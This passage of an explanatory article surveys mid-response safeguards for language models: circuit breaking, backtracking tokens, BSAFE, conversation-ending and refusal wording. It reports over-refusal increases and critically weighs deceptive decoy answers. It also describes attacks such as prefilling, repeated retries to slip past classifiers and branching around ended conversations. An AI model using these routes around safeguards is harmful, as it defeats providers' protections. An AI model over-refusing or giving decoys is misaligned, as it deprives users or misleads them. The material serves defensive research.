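JDA (2026), in *Azure AI Foundry Agent*, described a forensic engineering firm whose staff used an agent to search records of real accidents. When they looked up forklift cases, the factual descriptions triggered the violence filter, and the response failed with a technical message about an aborted stream. The alarm was false, since the descriptions were of the kind found in court records and insurance claims. The halt made the problem worse because staff couldn't tell from the message that a filter was involved or that different wording might help.

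Many programs automatically resend a request when they don't get a usable answer. This works well after a dropped connection but not after a refusal, because the same model will usually refuse again. Each attempt counts against the developer's usage limits, and Anthropic and Microsoft both charge for text streamed before the response was stopped. In categories where false alarms are rare, including biology, Anthropic also charges for refusals that come before any output, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards.

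Retries can weaken the safeguard too. The software picks tokens partly at random, so each attempt may produce a slightly different response, and the detector may miss one of them. If it missed 5% of harmful responses, independently each time, 14 attempts would give about an even chance that at least one got through. The true chance is probably lower because attempts at the same question resemble each other, but unlimited retries still give a harmful response more chances to get through, just as an attacker's repeated requests would. Anthropic recommends a retry limit for each request and a different model for the next attempt. If no other model is suitable, the application should stop and tell the user.

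### Ending the whole conversation

A halt normally ends only the current response, and the user can send another message straight away. In August 2025, Anthropic gave its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models the ability to end the whole conversation. Jackson (2025), in *Anthropic Gives Claude Power to End Harmful Conversations and Protect ‘Model Welfare’*, reported that Anthropic meant it for rare, extreme cases of persistent harm or abuse, such as requests for sexual material involving children or for information that would enable large-scale violence. The model, not an outside classifier, decides when to end the conversation.

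After Claude ends a conversation, the user can't add to it but can start a new one or branch from an earlier message, according to *Claude Models Can Now End Conversations in Extreme Cases, Says Anthropic*. The user's other conversations stay open. Claude doesn't end conversations that show signs of self-harm or a crisis, where doing so could leave someone without help.

This is a weak barrier against a determined attacker. Branching from an earlier message is much like the context reset that developers perform after a refusal, and the automated attacker built by Alfano and colleagues already worked by returning to earlier points in a session. Anthropic linked the feature to its research on model welfare, the question of whether an AI system's interests might matter morally, and didn't present it mainly as a barrier. It pointed to pre-release tests in which Claude showed a strong aversion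 to harmful tasks.

Anthropic has since banned users from "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models, as CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* reported. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced the new terms on October 8, and they took effect on November 12. Ordinary frustration, pushback, dark fiction and model testing are exempt.

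*Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (Sood, 2026) reports that ending the conversation is the main way of enforcing the rule and that the policy doesn't explicitly mention banning users. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* reported that Claude may end conversations both in its chat application and in Claude Code, a programming agent. Ending a conversation in Claude Code could leave a user's files half edited.

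Ending the conversation because of a detector's alarm makes sense only after a pattern of harmful requests, when another alarm is more likely to be right. The student who asked one reasonable question about cleaning products should still be able to ask another.

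## Training the model to produce gibberish instead

Halting a response requires a detector and outside software that acts on the alarm. A developer can instead change the model itself so that it can't finish a harmful answer. Zou and colleagues did this with a method they call circuit breaking, which makes the model produce meaningless text when its answer starts to become harmful. The method changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so it adds no computation when the model runs. The change also remains in place when people download the model and run it on their own computers, where no provider checks the output. However, anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to undo the change.

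Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but the model can still write the harmful answer if an attacker gets past the refusal. There are too many ways to do that for a developer to train against them all. Zou and colleagues reasoned that a harmful answer depends on similar internal states whatever the prompt, so they targeted those states.

### Two datasets and two copies of the model

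Their technique, representation rerouting, uses two datasets. The researchers had a language model without safety restrictions write the circuit breaker set, which contains harmful requests and answers. The retain set contains text on which the model should behave as it did before, including ordinary conversations and XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous. Llama 3, one of the two models in the main tests, already refused many harmful requests, so the researchers added refusals to its retain set to preserve that behaviour.

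They also gave Llama 3 harmful answers with the user's request removed. A model that reads a harmful request tends to enter the states that lead to a refusal, but the researchers needed the states that arise once an attacker has bypassed the refusal. Adding these examples cut the average success rate of six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%.

Training uses two copies of the model. One stays frozen as a reference for the original behavior. The other starts out identical, and training adjusts a small set of extra weights attached to it. Both copies process the same text, and training compares their activations at two of the model's layers.

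Write $\text{rep}_{\mathcal{M}}(x)$ for the frozen copy's activations on a text $x$, and $\text{rep}_{cb}(x)$ for those of the copy in training. A loss is a number that training tries to make small. On a harmful text $x_s$, the rerouting loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \text{ReLU}\left(\cos\left(\text{rep}_{\mathcal{M}}(x_s),\ \text{rep}_{cb}(x_s)\right)\right)$$

The cosine is 1 when the two sets of activations point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they are opposite. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so pushing the activations past a right angle doesn't lower the loss any further.

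On a text $x_r$ from the retain set, the loss is the distance between the two copies' activations, which keeps the model's behaviour on ordinary text close to the original:

$$\mathcal{L}_r = \left\lVert \text{rep}_{\mathcal{M}}(x_r) - \text{rep}_{cb}(x_r) \right\rVert_2$$

The total is a weighted sum, and the weights change with the training step $t$, out of $T$ steps in all:

$$\mathcal{L} = c_s\mathcal{L}_s + c_r\mathcal{L}_r, \qquad c_s = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right), \qquad c_r = \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}$$

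For Llama 3, $\alpha$ was 10 and $T$ was 150, so the weight on rerouting fell from about 10 to 5 while the weight on retention rose from about 0 to 5. Training mainly disrupts the harmful states at first, then gradually gives more weight to protecting everything else. The whole run took 20 minutes on one graphics processor. Anyone implementing the schedule should use the final version of the paper, because an earlier version, *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Short Circuiting* (2024), printed the two weights the other way round, which contradicted its own description of the schedule.

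### An example with two numbers

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how the losses work. Suppose the frozen copy's state is (3, 4) when it reads the dangerous sentence of the chemistry answer. The copy in training starts in the same place and moves:

| State of the copy in training | Cosine with (3, 4) | Rerouting loss |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 1 | 1 |
| (5, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
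| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, −5) | −0.8 | 0 |

Suppose the safety advice at the start of the answer gives (2, 1) in the frozen copy, but training has accidentally moved it to (2.3, 1.4) in the copy being trained. The retain loss is the distance between them, 0.5. If this happens halfway through training, with the harmful state at (5, 0), the weights are 7.5 and 2.5 and the total loss is 7.5 × 0.6 + 2.5 × 0.5 = 5.75. By the last step both weights are 5, so the same damage would add 2.5 to the total instead of 1.25.

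The cosine doesn't depend on length, so (8, −6) scores the same as (4, −3). The researchers found that activations often grew much longer once the answer started to break down, although the training didn't directly reward this.

### Why the text falls apart

The rerouting loss penalizes one direction but doesn't specify where the state should go instead. Suppose (1, 0) is the direction of states that lead to a refusal. The states (4, −3) and (−4, 3) are both at right angles to the harmful state, so both have a loss of zero and training doesn't favor either one. But their cosines with the refusal direction are 0.8 and −0.8, respectively.

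The model's internal state has thousands of dimensions, so many directions are at right angles to the harmful one, and most of them probably don't correspond to anything the model would normally write. The later layers learned to turn familiar states into words, so an unfamiliar state produces badly chosen tokens. Those tokens then become input for the next step, which makes recovery harder.

Keeping a model away from harmful states does not necessarily make it refuse. *How Alignment Routes* (2026), a study of how models turn the recognition of sensitive content into a response, cites 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues, who found that harmfulness and refusal have distinct directions inside a model. A model's internal state can therefore move away from the harmfulness direction without moving toward the refusal direction.

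Zou and colleagues accept incoherent output because they want the new state to be as unhelpful as possible for producing the harmful answer. They mention steering the state toward a refusal or the end-of-text token, but leave both to future work.

The outputs printed later in the paper are messier than the one in its opening figure. In the figure, a model starts to write bomb instructions, reaches "Start with" and then produces a row of end-of-text tokens. Software normally stops at that token, so a user would see something like a halt. In one of the later outputs, the researchers gave Mistral 7B, the other model in the main tests, the start of a drug recipe, and it continued with fragments such as "ain" and "ista", repeated several times. In another, they disguised the drug's name, and the model got a little further, wrote that the step was not possible, and then repeated the word "is".

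The chemistry student might therefore read that the combination producing the most gas is "ain ain ista". Or the answer might turn to gibberish before that point, because the disruption often starts early. In several tests, the activations had already changed while the model was reading the opening the researchers supplied. This may be partly because the researchers apply the rerouting loss to users' requests as well as to answers.

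### What the 2024 tests found

The main tests used Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, which were small even in 2024 and are far behind current models. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded before and after rerouting.

| Test | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, after | Mistral, before | Mistral, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 12.4% | 1.2% | 57.8% | 4.9% |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 84.9% | 3.3% | 95.0% | 4.9% |
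| Average of ten tests | 38.1% | 3.8% | 76.7% | 9.8% |

The second row is the most relevant to harm that appears partway through a response. Llama 3 refused most plain requests, but it usually continued a harmful answer that someone else had begun. After rerouting, this attack worked only slightly more often than a plain request.

The models lost little of their general ability. Llama 3's score on a conversation test went from 8.05 to 8.00, and its average on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests went from 68.8 to 68.3. A Mistral model that other researchers had trained against one specific attack did worse on both conversation and resistance to attacks. It scored 6.00 on the conversation test, compared with 7.60 for the original model and 7.53 after rerouting, and attacks still succeeded 31.7% of the time on average.

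Zou and colleagues also tested harmful tool calls, using 100 requests such as emailing someone a convincing message about a fake lottery win. Rerouting reduced the share of requests that Llama 3 carried out from 58% to 8%. When the software forced the model to begin its response with the name of the tool, rerouting reduced the share from 82% to 14%. A written instruction to avoid harm reduced the shares only to 29% and 78%. With rerouting, the model's score on ordinary tool use rose slightly, from 74.8 to 76.0.

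How well the method works depends heavily on which harms are in the training data. When the researchers trained a model only on chemical and biological examples, attacks in that category succeeded 1.6% of the time, but attacks involving cybercrime succeeded 59.0% of the time. A developer can't assume that training against one kind of harm will protect against others.

The most useful test for choosing between gibberish and a halt compares rerouting with a probe. The researchers trained probes on the same data. When a probe flagged any token, the system stopped and showed a refusal message. They set the threshold so that both methods refused about the same share of ordinary requests.

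| Average attack success over five tests | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.6% | 80.6% |
| With a simple probe | 9.0% | 19.0% |
| With a slightly larger probe | 6.8% | 14.3% |
| With rerouting | 3.1% | 11.2% |

Rerouting did better, but the larger probe came fairly close, and its users got a readable message. The comparison somewhat favors the probes, since the attackers didn't know about them and didn't try to fool them. But these were very small probes from 2024, and the production systems described earlier are designed much more carefully. I doubt the gap is a good guide to how the two approaches compare today.

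### More refusals of harmless requests

Zou and colleagues checked for over-refusal on 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Llama 3's refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2%, and Mistral's rose from 2.0% to 3.4%. Claude 3 Opus, a leading model at the time, refused 20.6%.

An increase of four percentage points in refusals is large for a safeguard that runs on every request. It would mean 40,000 more refusals per million requests, whereas the Anthropic system that Cunningham and colleagues ran on real traffic flagged about 500 per million in total. The two figures come from different models and users, so the comparison is only rough.

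Critics found a much bigger increase in refusals on harder prompts. *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, which the forum user mikes (2024) posted a few days after the code was released, reported a rise from 4% to 38.5% on OR-Bench. That benchmark consists of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, which models tend to refuse too often, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench*. The retain set already contained XSTest, whose questions are also safe but alarming, so some examples of this kind were evidently not enough.

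In one example from the discussion under *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, the altered Llama 3 refused to help someone who had Covid, could barely breathe and wanted treatment "without breaking the law". It also refused when a user mentioned a neighbour who dealt drugs and liked guns, whereas the original model replied with sympathy. The critics suspected that the model had become more sensitive to certain words. Another participant replied that this couldn't be the whole explanation, because the model also refused harmful requests that contained none of those words, including some in French.

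The reply about the neighbour was an ordinary "I cannot provide information", so at least some of the 38.5% were coherent refusals rather than gibberish. A clear refusal is better for the user than gibberish, but it also means the training changed which requests the model would answer. A developer who adopts the method to catch harm late in a response may end up with a model that refuses more requests at the start.

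One reader thought this was acceptable, because a prompt asking for help installing Python "without unauthorized access" looks suspicious. The critics answered that the easiest way to make a model harder to attack is to make it refuse more readily, so the paper's gains look smaller once the extra refusals are counted. This seems right to me for the comparison with the original model, but less so for the comparison with probes, because that comparison held refusals on WildChat roughly equal. The critics still called the method a major step forward.

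Later attacks succeeded against models with circuit breakers, so the 2024 figures don't show how well such a model would resist a determined attacker now.

### Steering toward a refusal

If moving away from the harmful direction isn't enough to produce a refusal, a developer could also try to choose which direction to move toward. In the two-number example, this would mean adding a reward for a high cosine with (1, 0), so that (4, −3) scores higher than (−4, 3). Research from 2026 suggests that such directions exist and that a developer has some choice among them.

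*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) examined Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google. Strengthening one group of internal features made the model answer ordinary prompts with the language of a safety refusal, while strengthening a different group produced more evasive replies. Suppressing the first group in a late layer changed the wording of the model's refusals from "I cannot provide instructions" to impersonal warnings such as "This is a dangerous request". Control over the wording would be useful because a warning about the hazard would help the chemistry student more than a statement about what the model can't do.

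These experiments steered the model while it was running, on ordinary prompts that deserved an answer. They show that researchers can produce a readable refusal by intervening inside the model, but a working safeguard must also refuse only when the response is harmful.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) addresses when to act by proposing a gate that opens when a detector fires and affects the whole response. It argues against removing a fixed set of directions from the model's activations, because later layers can route around the change. The researchers trained the detector to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones with alarming wording, a distinction the altered Llama 3 handled badly. They also found a similar refusal direction in models with quite different internal designs, so the approach may not depend on one type of model.

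Relying on a detector for the gate removes part of the original appeal of circuit breaking, because the developer has to run and maintain the detector. This detector classifies prompts, so it would need further testing before anyone relied on it to change a half-written response. A developer who wants a readable refusal at that point can also train the model to backtrack and write one.

### What gibberish does to users and software

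Garbled text looks like a software failure, so the student would probably assume that the chatbot had crashed and waste time trying again. An honest user who understood that the chemistry was the problem could ask about ventilation instead, but nothing on the screen shows that it was.

Gibberish also gives the user no stated decision to appeal. After a halt, the application can receive a category and a short explanation, and the provider can record that a classifier fired. When the weights cause the breakdown, there may be no such record. If the student complains, support staff see a strange answer in the log and have to guess whether a safeguard, a bug or a bad setting caused it. The provider also can't easily count its false alarms, so they are hard to reduce.

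Programs that read the model's output have a similar problem, because the service reports an ordinary stop reason whether the model rambles until it reaches the length limit or produces an end-of-text token. The checks for refusals described earlier would find nothing.

Suppose a company uses a model to fill in safety sheets for its warehouse, with one field for storage advice and another for first aid. If gibberish breaks the sheet's format, the company's software rejects the sheet and someone notices. But if the format is intact and only the first-aid field is gibberish, the software may save the sheet, and the error could go unnoticed until a worker needs the advice.

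Broken tool calls could be worse, because a call can be valid and still contain the wrong file name or recipient. The tests of harmful tool calls measured how often the model carried out the harmful request, so a garbled call that deleted the wrong folder would have counted as a success for the safeguard. A developer who uses rerouting in an agent should therefore have the surrounding software check every call before running it, and test what the broken calls would do.

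Zou and colleagues suggest a remedy for most of these problems. The breakdown causes a large change in the model's activations, so a provider could detect it with a probe, stop the response and tell the user that the model won't continue. The gibberish then serves as a backup, because an attacker may still get nonsense instead of instructions if the probe fails. The probe is the kind of outside software that the method was supposed to make unnecessary, but it is a small addition for a provider that already runs detectors. I see little reason for such a provider to show users the raw gibberish.

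When people download a model, the provider can't count on them to run the probe. Training the model to produce gibberish may then be the only way to interrupt a harmful response, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how many harmless answers it also garbles.

### Decoy answers

A decoy is an answer that looks helpful but is deliberately false or useless. Like gibberish, it withholds the dangerous information without a refusal, but the reader isn't supposed to notice.

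Decoys are meant to waste an attacker's time. A refusal, a halt and a page of gibberish all show an attacker that the attempt has failed. A convincing decoy might instead lead an automated attacker, like the one Alfano and colleagues built, to record a success and move on, or lead a human attacker to spend weeks on a procedure that can't work.

This defence works only while the attacker believes the answer. An attacker who asks for code can run it and see that it fails, and one who asks for a procedure can put the same question to the model several times, or to a second model, and compare the results. Careful attackers, who are probably the most dangerous, are also the most likely to check. Once people know that a provider uses decoys, all its users, not only attackers, will have reason to doubt every answer.

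A clear but false answer can harm a wrongly flagged user much more than gibberish. Nobody would act on "ain ain ista", but the student might well trust a paragraph that names the wrong products as the dangerous pair, and then store the truly dangerous ones side by side. A nurse who asks about overdoses could get a false threshold. Neither would know to seek a second opinion or complain, so the provider might never learn that the alarm was wrong.

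If only 9% of alarms are correct, as in the earlier example, about ten honest people receive false information for each attacker who does. In medicine or chemistry, one believable falsehood can injure someone. A second check would reduce the number of honest people misled, but not the harm to those who still are.

Decoys also conflict with the standard in Claude's Constitution that a model should say when it is not helping. Quietly weakening an answer breaks this standard too, but a decoy is a more serious breach because it gives the user false information, not just a true answer that is worse than they think.

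Decoys would be easier to justify in a narrow investigation, where human reviewers have already concluded that an account belongs to an attacker and checked that the false answer would be harmless if believed. But by then the provider has enough evidence to close the account, so the decoy would have to achieve something that closing it would not, such as keeping the attacker occupied while investigators find out who else is involved.

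## Going back and refusing with an explanation

A refusal the student can read avoids most of the problems with gibberish and decoys. But ordinary safety training gives a model little practice at refusing partway through an answer.

### Why refusal training mostly affects the opening

Developers usually teach a model to refuse by showing it harmful requests paired with refusals, or by rewarding refusals over harmful answers. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that this training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response, a problem it called shallow safety alignment. On 330 harmful requests, Llama 2 7B Chat, an early Meta chat model, began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time.

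These openings alone can prevent most harmful answers. The base version of Llama 2, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same requests. When the researchers forced its answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. A base model has already learned from its training text to continue an apology with a refusal, so safety training that teaches only the apology can be enough for a model to pass ordinary tests.

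Suppose the model starts a harmful answer with probability 0.5 and, once started, continues it with probability 0.9. The chance of a harmful answer is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Training that cuts the first number to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged reduces the chance to 0.0009. But if an attacker writes the harmful opening, the chance is still 0.9. This is called a prefilling attack, and it works on any service that lets users write the start of the model's answer. Llama 2 Chat gave a harmful answer 42.1% of the time when prefilled with five tokens of harmful text, and 57.0% of the time with 40 tokens.

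Qi and colleagues give two reasons why training doesn't teach a model to refuse after a harmful opening. First, people who write example answers don't write half of a harmful one and then refuse. Second, once a model has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening during training, so training rarely penalizes it for continuing one.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason why training on refusals mainly affects their first few tokens. Training adjusts a token's score in proportion to how far its probability falls short of 1. If the model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 0.01, the adjustment is proportional to 0.99. After "I cannot help with", the model might already give the next token a probability of 0.95, so the adjustment is proportional to only 0.05. The researchers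 proved that when the later tokens have probabilities close to 1, training leaves those positions almost unchanged. In the models they measured, these probabilities were only around 0.5, so the proof describes an idealized case.

The same tendency to continue in the established direction can take over partway through a response. Lyu and colleagues cut refusals off at a random point, added a short harmful phrase such as "To make a bomb, you can", and let the model continue. Llama 2 Chat and Gemma 2 9B gave harmful answers in more than 75% of these attempts. The chemistry answer is similar in that its safe beginning doesn't prevent the rest from being harmful.

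Most of this evidence comes from small, old models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, cautions that the findings hold for selected models and settings. But *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes current models' alignment as shallow.

### Teaching a model to refuse later

The obvious remedy is to train on the missing examples. Qi and colleagues built examples that contain a harmful request, the first 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, and then an abrupt refusal. They fine-tuned Llama 2 Chat on 256 sets of requests and answers, mixed with ordinary instructions. When 40 tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, the fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer 4.5% of the time, down from 57.0% before fine-tuning. Its win rate on a general helpfulness test fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

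This training works best on the kind of failure it included. Lyu and colleagues compared it with a version that inserts harmful text inside a refusal. For each training example, they tried 32 random positions, chose the one where the model was most likely to continue the harmful text, and trained the model to refuse from there. The table shows how often Llama 2 Chat gave a harmful answer after 50 tokens of inserted harmful text.

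| Training | Harm at the start | Harm inside a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| Refusals after a harmful opening | 9.0% | 22.3% |
| Refusals after harm at the worst position | 11.0% | 3.4% |

Models also struggle to refuse after longer harmful passages. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) planted up to 2,500 tokens of harmful text. After 500 tokens, a Gemma 2 model trained to refuse midway refused 58.1% of the requests in one standard set, compared with 0.4% for the ordinary model. Claude Sonnet 4, a much stronger model from 2025, refused less than 25% of the time after only 100 tokens.

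Other researchers have changed the training itself. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that putting the training examples in a better order made the model suppress unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly at positions 20 to 100. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, also reports an effect that lasts through the reasoning and the final answer. Both results are encouraging, but they concern changes in token probabilities, so a developer would still have to test whether the model stops partway through a harmful response.

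Zhang, Estornell and colleagues found a way to get a model to refuse partway through a response without further training. Chat software puts a short marker at the start of each of the model's turns, and the refusals in training nearly always come right after that marker, so their method inserts it again mid-response. Every 100 tokens, the software copies the response so far, adds the marker, and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software shows it and ends the response. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the model continues the original response.

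This restored Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95%, even after 500 tokens of planted harmful text. It raised the Gemma 2 model's rate from 0.4% to 90.8%. The test identified refusals by phrases such as "I cannot", so it didn't measure whether they told the user anything useful.

The technique could also help when an outside detector flags harmful output. The software could insert the marker at that point and get a refusal from the same model, which still has the conversation in its context. A developer would have to test this combination, since the published experiments inserted the marker at fixed intervals.

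### The reset token

A late refusal still leaves the harmful fragment above it. Backtracking removes the fragment. In the original version, which Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, developed at Meta and Carnegie Mellon, it works like this:

1. The model starts to write a harmful answer.
2. It produces a special token that means "reset".
3. It writes a new answer from the beginning. The unsafe fragment stays in its context, which may help it avoid the same mistake.
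4. The software deletes everything up to and including the reset token and shows the user what remains.

The model first learns this by supervised fine-tuning, which means imitating examples. Each example has a prompt $x$, a safe answer $y^+$ and an unsafe answer $y^-$. The researchers cut the unsafe answer off at random points until a safety classifier judged the fragment unsafe. A fragment that is too short contains no sign of harm, and one that is too long teaches the model to waste tokens. With $\oplus$ joining pieces of text, training minimizes

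$$-\log p(\text{reset} \oplus y^+ \mid x \oplus \text{prefix}(y^-)) - \log p(y^+ \mid x)$$

The first term trains the model to reset after an unsafe fragment and then answer safely, and the second trains it to answer safely from the start. Neither term rewards the model for producing the fragment, since rewarding that would make harmful answers more likely.

After imitation training alone, Llama 3 8B reset on only 0.2% of the safety test prompts. The second stage, direct preference optimization, trains the model on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the better one relative to the worse. In some pairs, the better response is an unsafe fragment followed by a reset and a safe answer, and the worse is the complete unsafe answer. In others, the better response is a safe answer, and the worse starts safely, resets for no reason and turns unsafe. After this stage, Llama reset on 49.9%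 of the test prompts.

Many of those resets were unnecessary, since the same model trained without backtracking gave unsafe answers to only 5.2% of the prompts. The unnecessary resets may be partly due to the training pairs, none of which penalized the model for abandoning one safe answer to write another. The researchers considered adding such pairs but left them out for simplicity. In tests unrelated to safety, the model almost never reset.

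The whole process used 12,260 pairs of ordinary answers and 1,367 pairs about safety. An earlier attempt with equal amounts of each made the model much less helpful without making it meaningfully safer.

| Unsafe answers | Llama 3 8B, standard training | With backtracking | Gemma 2 2B, standard training | With backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmful prompts | 5.2% | 1.5% | 10.8% | 6.1% |
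| Harmful opening planted | 85.0% | 2.6% | 50.4% | 11.6% |
| At least one in ten attempts | 66% | 16% | Over 80% | 39% |

The models are small by today's standards, so these numbers are mainly of historical interest. Llama's score on a conversation test rose from 6.68 to 7.12, while Gemma's fell from 5.20 to 4.96. As the last row shows, backtracking made the repeated requests discussed earlier less useful to an attacker, but ten attempts were still much more likely to succeed than one.

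### Removing only the harmful passage

A reset discards the whole response, so if a model has written pages of correct code and then adds an offensive comment, it would be better to remove only the comment. In *BSAFE*, Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to do this. After a harmful passage, the model produces a backtrack token, repeats the passage exactly, produces a replace token and writes a safe substitute before continuing the answer.

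A model can have a separate backtrack token for each rule, such as one for toxicity and one for medical advice. An operator can then adjust how likely the model is to use each token. For example, a company that serves medical researchers could make the medical token less likely without changing the others.

For training, the researchers had a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model write 128,000 questions and answers that turned harmful at some point, with a correction for each harmful passage. They then tested the trained models on answers that began helpfully and turned toxic. On Gemma 2 9B, these attacks succeeded 52% of the time against the ordinary model, 45% against a model trained to reset and 9% against BSAFE.

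The 45% figure may make the reset token look worse than it is. The test description attributes its reset method to Qi and colleagues, who train a model to refuse partway through a response without deleting anything. The test set also had only 100 examples, in the same format as BSAFE's own training data. The scoring rule is sensible, however. An attack counted as a success if the model gave any harmful information, even if it then refused to say more.

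*Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) simplified the method. The model outputs one token for the type of violation and another for the number of tokens to remove. The software deletes those tokens, and the model continues from the point before the violation without having to repeat the harmful text.

BSAFE's training data also made the model's answers worse. When a stronger model compared answers to ordinary requests, it preferred the BSAFE-trained model to the original model only 28.2% of the time. The new method starts with good, safe answers and inserts a harmful passage into each, so the correct continuation is the rest of the safe answer. The model trained on this data won 49.4% of comparisons, about even with the original model.

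Anyone implementing this would probably need to correct the printed formula for the training examples. In it, the text the model reads stops before the harmful passage, so the command to step back would delete harmless words. Presumably that text should include the harmful passage, and the model should get no reward for producing it.

The model then practises on its own responses. A second language model checks each one for violations and assigns a reward:

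| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Safe response, no backtracking | +1 |
| Violation, followed by a safe and useful correction | +1 |
| Violation, followed by a poor or unsafe correction | −0.2 |
| Backtracking from harmless text | −0.5 |
| Violation, no backtracking | −1 |

Suppose the model's last passage is harmful with probability $q$, and any correction it makes will succeed. Backtracking has an expected reward of $q - 0.5(1-q)$, and continuing has an expected reward of $(1-q) - q$, so backtracking is better when $q$ exceeds 3/7, or about 43%. A developer who wants fewer interruptions can raise the penalty for backtracking from harmless text.

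The equal rewards in the first two rows are harder to justify, because a model gets the same reward for writing something harmful and fixing it as for never writing it. This is a poor incentive if the user reads the response as it is generated, though it makes no difference if the user sees only the corrected text. Rewarding a correction slightly less than a clean answer would probably help.

Across five small Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, harmful requests succeeded 1% to 2% of the time after this training, compared with 24% to 28% for the ordinary models. Attacks that planted harmful text in the middle of an answer succeeded 3% to 7% of the time, compared with 68% to 81% for the ordinary models and 13% to 18% for models with circuit breakers. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed.

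The backtracking itself accounts for much of the gain. In one comparison, the full method allowed 1% of harmful requests to succeed. Blocking the backtracking tokens raised this to 18%, and blocking them only in the middle of responses raised it to 7%.

### The same response under each method

Suppose the chemistry answer so far reads "Never mix cleaning products. Open a window if your eyes sting. The combination that makes the most gas is". If each word counts as one token, the first 11 tokens are good advice and the last 8 lead toward the harm. The goal is to replace those 8 with "I won't explain how to produce the gas", which is also 8 tokens.

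| Method | Draft tokens kept | Draft tokens discarded | Tokens written after the model notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset, then refuse | 0 | 19 | 9: the reset token and the refusal |
| Reset, then restore the advice | 0 | 19 | 20: the reset token, the advice again and the refusal |
| Replace the passage (BSAFE) | 11 | 8 | 18: two control tokens, the passage again and the refusal |
| Step back a set distance | 11 | 8 | 10: two control tokens and the refusal |

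If the safe part had been 500 tokens long, restoring it after a reset would take 500 tokens, but the last two rows wouldn't change. The number of tokens BSAFE adds depends instead on the length of the harmful passage, because the model writes that passage twice. Sel, Keshava and colleagues found that their method used an average of 72.6 fewer tokens per corrected response than BSAFE, which saves roughly three seconds at typical speeds.

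Deleting a set number of tokens requires the model to count correctly. If it asks to remove 6 tokens instead of 8, the words "The combination" stay on the screen and the next sentence makes no sense. In a longer answer, the same error could leave an ingredient's name behind. Having the model repeat the passage it wants to delete is slower, but it lets the software check that it is deleting the right words.

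As with a halt, the software should also remove earlier text that looked harmless on its own but turns out to be part of a dangerous procedure.

### What happens when the text is already on the screen

All three methods assume that the software can delete text before anyone reads it. If the response is streamed, the developer has to delay the text or visibly retract it, which has the drawbacks already described for halting.

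A reset token works poorly with streaming because it can arrive at any point and cancel everything before it. The software would have to hold the entire response until it was complete to guarantee that the user never sees a discarded fragment. At 80 tokens a second, a 400-token answer would appear after five seconds instead of almost immediately.

If the model steps back a set distance, the software only needs a buffer as long as the longest expected correction. Holding back 40 tokens delays the start by half a second, after which the text appears at normal speed. But if the model later has to remove 60 tokens, 20 of them have already reached the reader, and the software has to delete those in front of the reader.

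Backtracking slows responses even when nobody sees the discarded text. On harmful test prompts, Zhang, Chi and colleagues found that users waited about a second longer for the first useful token, and the system produced about 12% fewer useful tokens per second. Making the model slightly less likely to produce the reset token removed most of the slowdown and kept safety at a similar level.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, offer a design with a more predictable delay. They trained a model from scratch on text with a short safety verdict after every passage of up to about 100 words. The model learns to write these verdicts on its own output and to stop if it judges a passage unsafe. The software could hold each passage until its verdict arrives, so the buffer would never need to hold more than one passage. The experiments used a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and training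 a large model from scratch this way would take much more resources than fine-tuning it to backtrack.

Even if the user's screen hides the discarded fragment, an attacker can read it when a developer's interface exposes the raw tokens. People who run a downloaded model themselves can always read it. The software should probably also remove the fragment from the saved conversation, for the same reason as after a halt.

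### What the refusal should contain

A good refusal partway through a response tells the user that the answer stopped, what the model won't continue, and what it can still do. For the chemistry student, it might read:

> I've stopped here because this answer was starting to explain how to produce a toxic gas. I won't go into which products make the most gas, or in what amounts. The safety advice above still applies, and I can explain how to store these products or what to do if someone breathes the fumes.

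The first sentence keeps the student from mistaking a fragment for a complete answer. The second shows which part caused the problem, so that an honest user can ask about the rest. The last gives them something to do next. If the software has removed text that the student may have seen, the model should mention that too. If the student never saw the fragment, "I've stopped here" would be confusing, and the model can just explain what it is leaving out.

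The refusal shouldn't speculate about the student's motives, because the detection may be a false alarm. It also shouldn't repeat the dangerous detail, which is a risk with backtracking because the fragment is still in the model's context. A sentence like "I won't explain why mixing these two products is so effective" would reveal the answer if it named the products.

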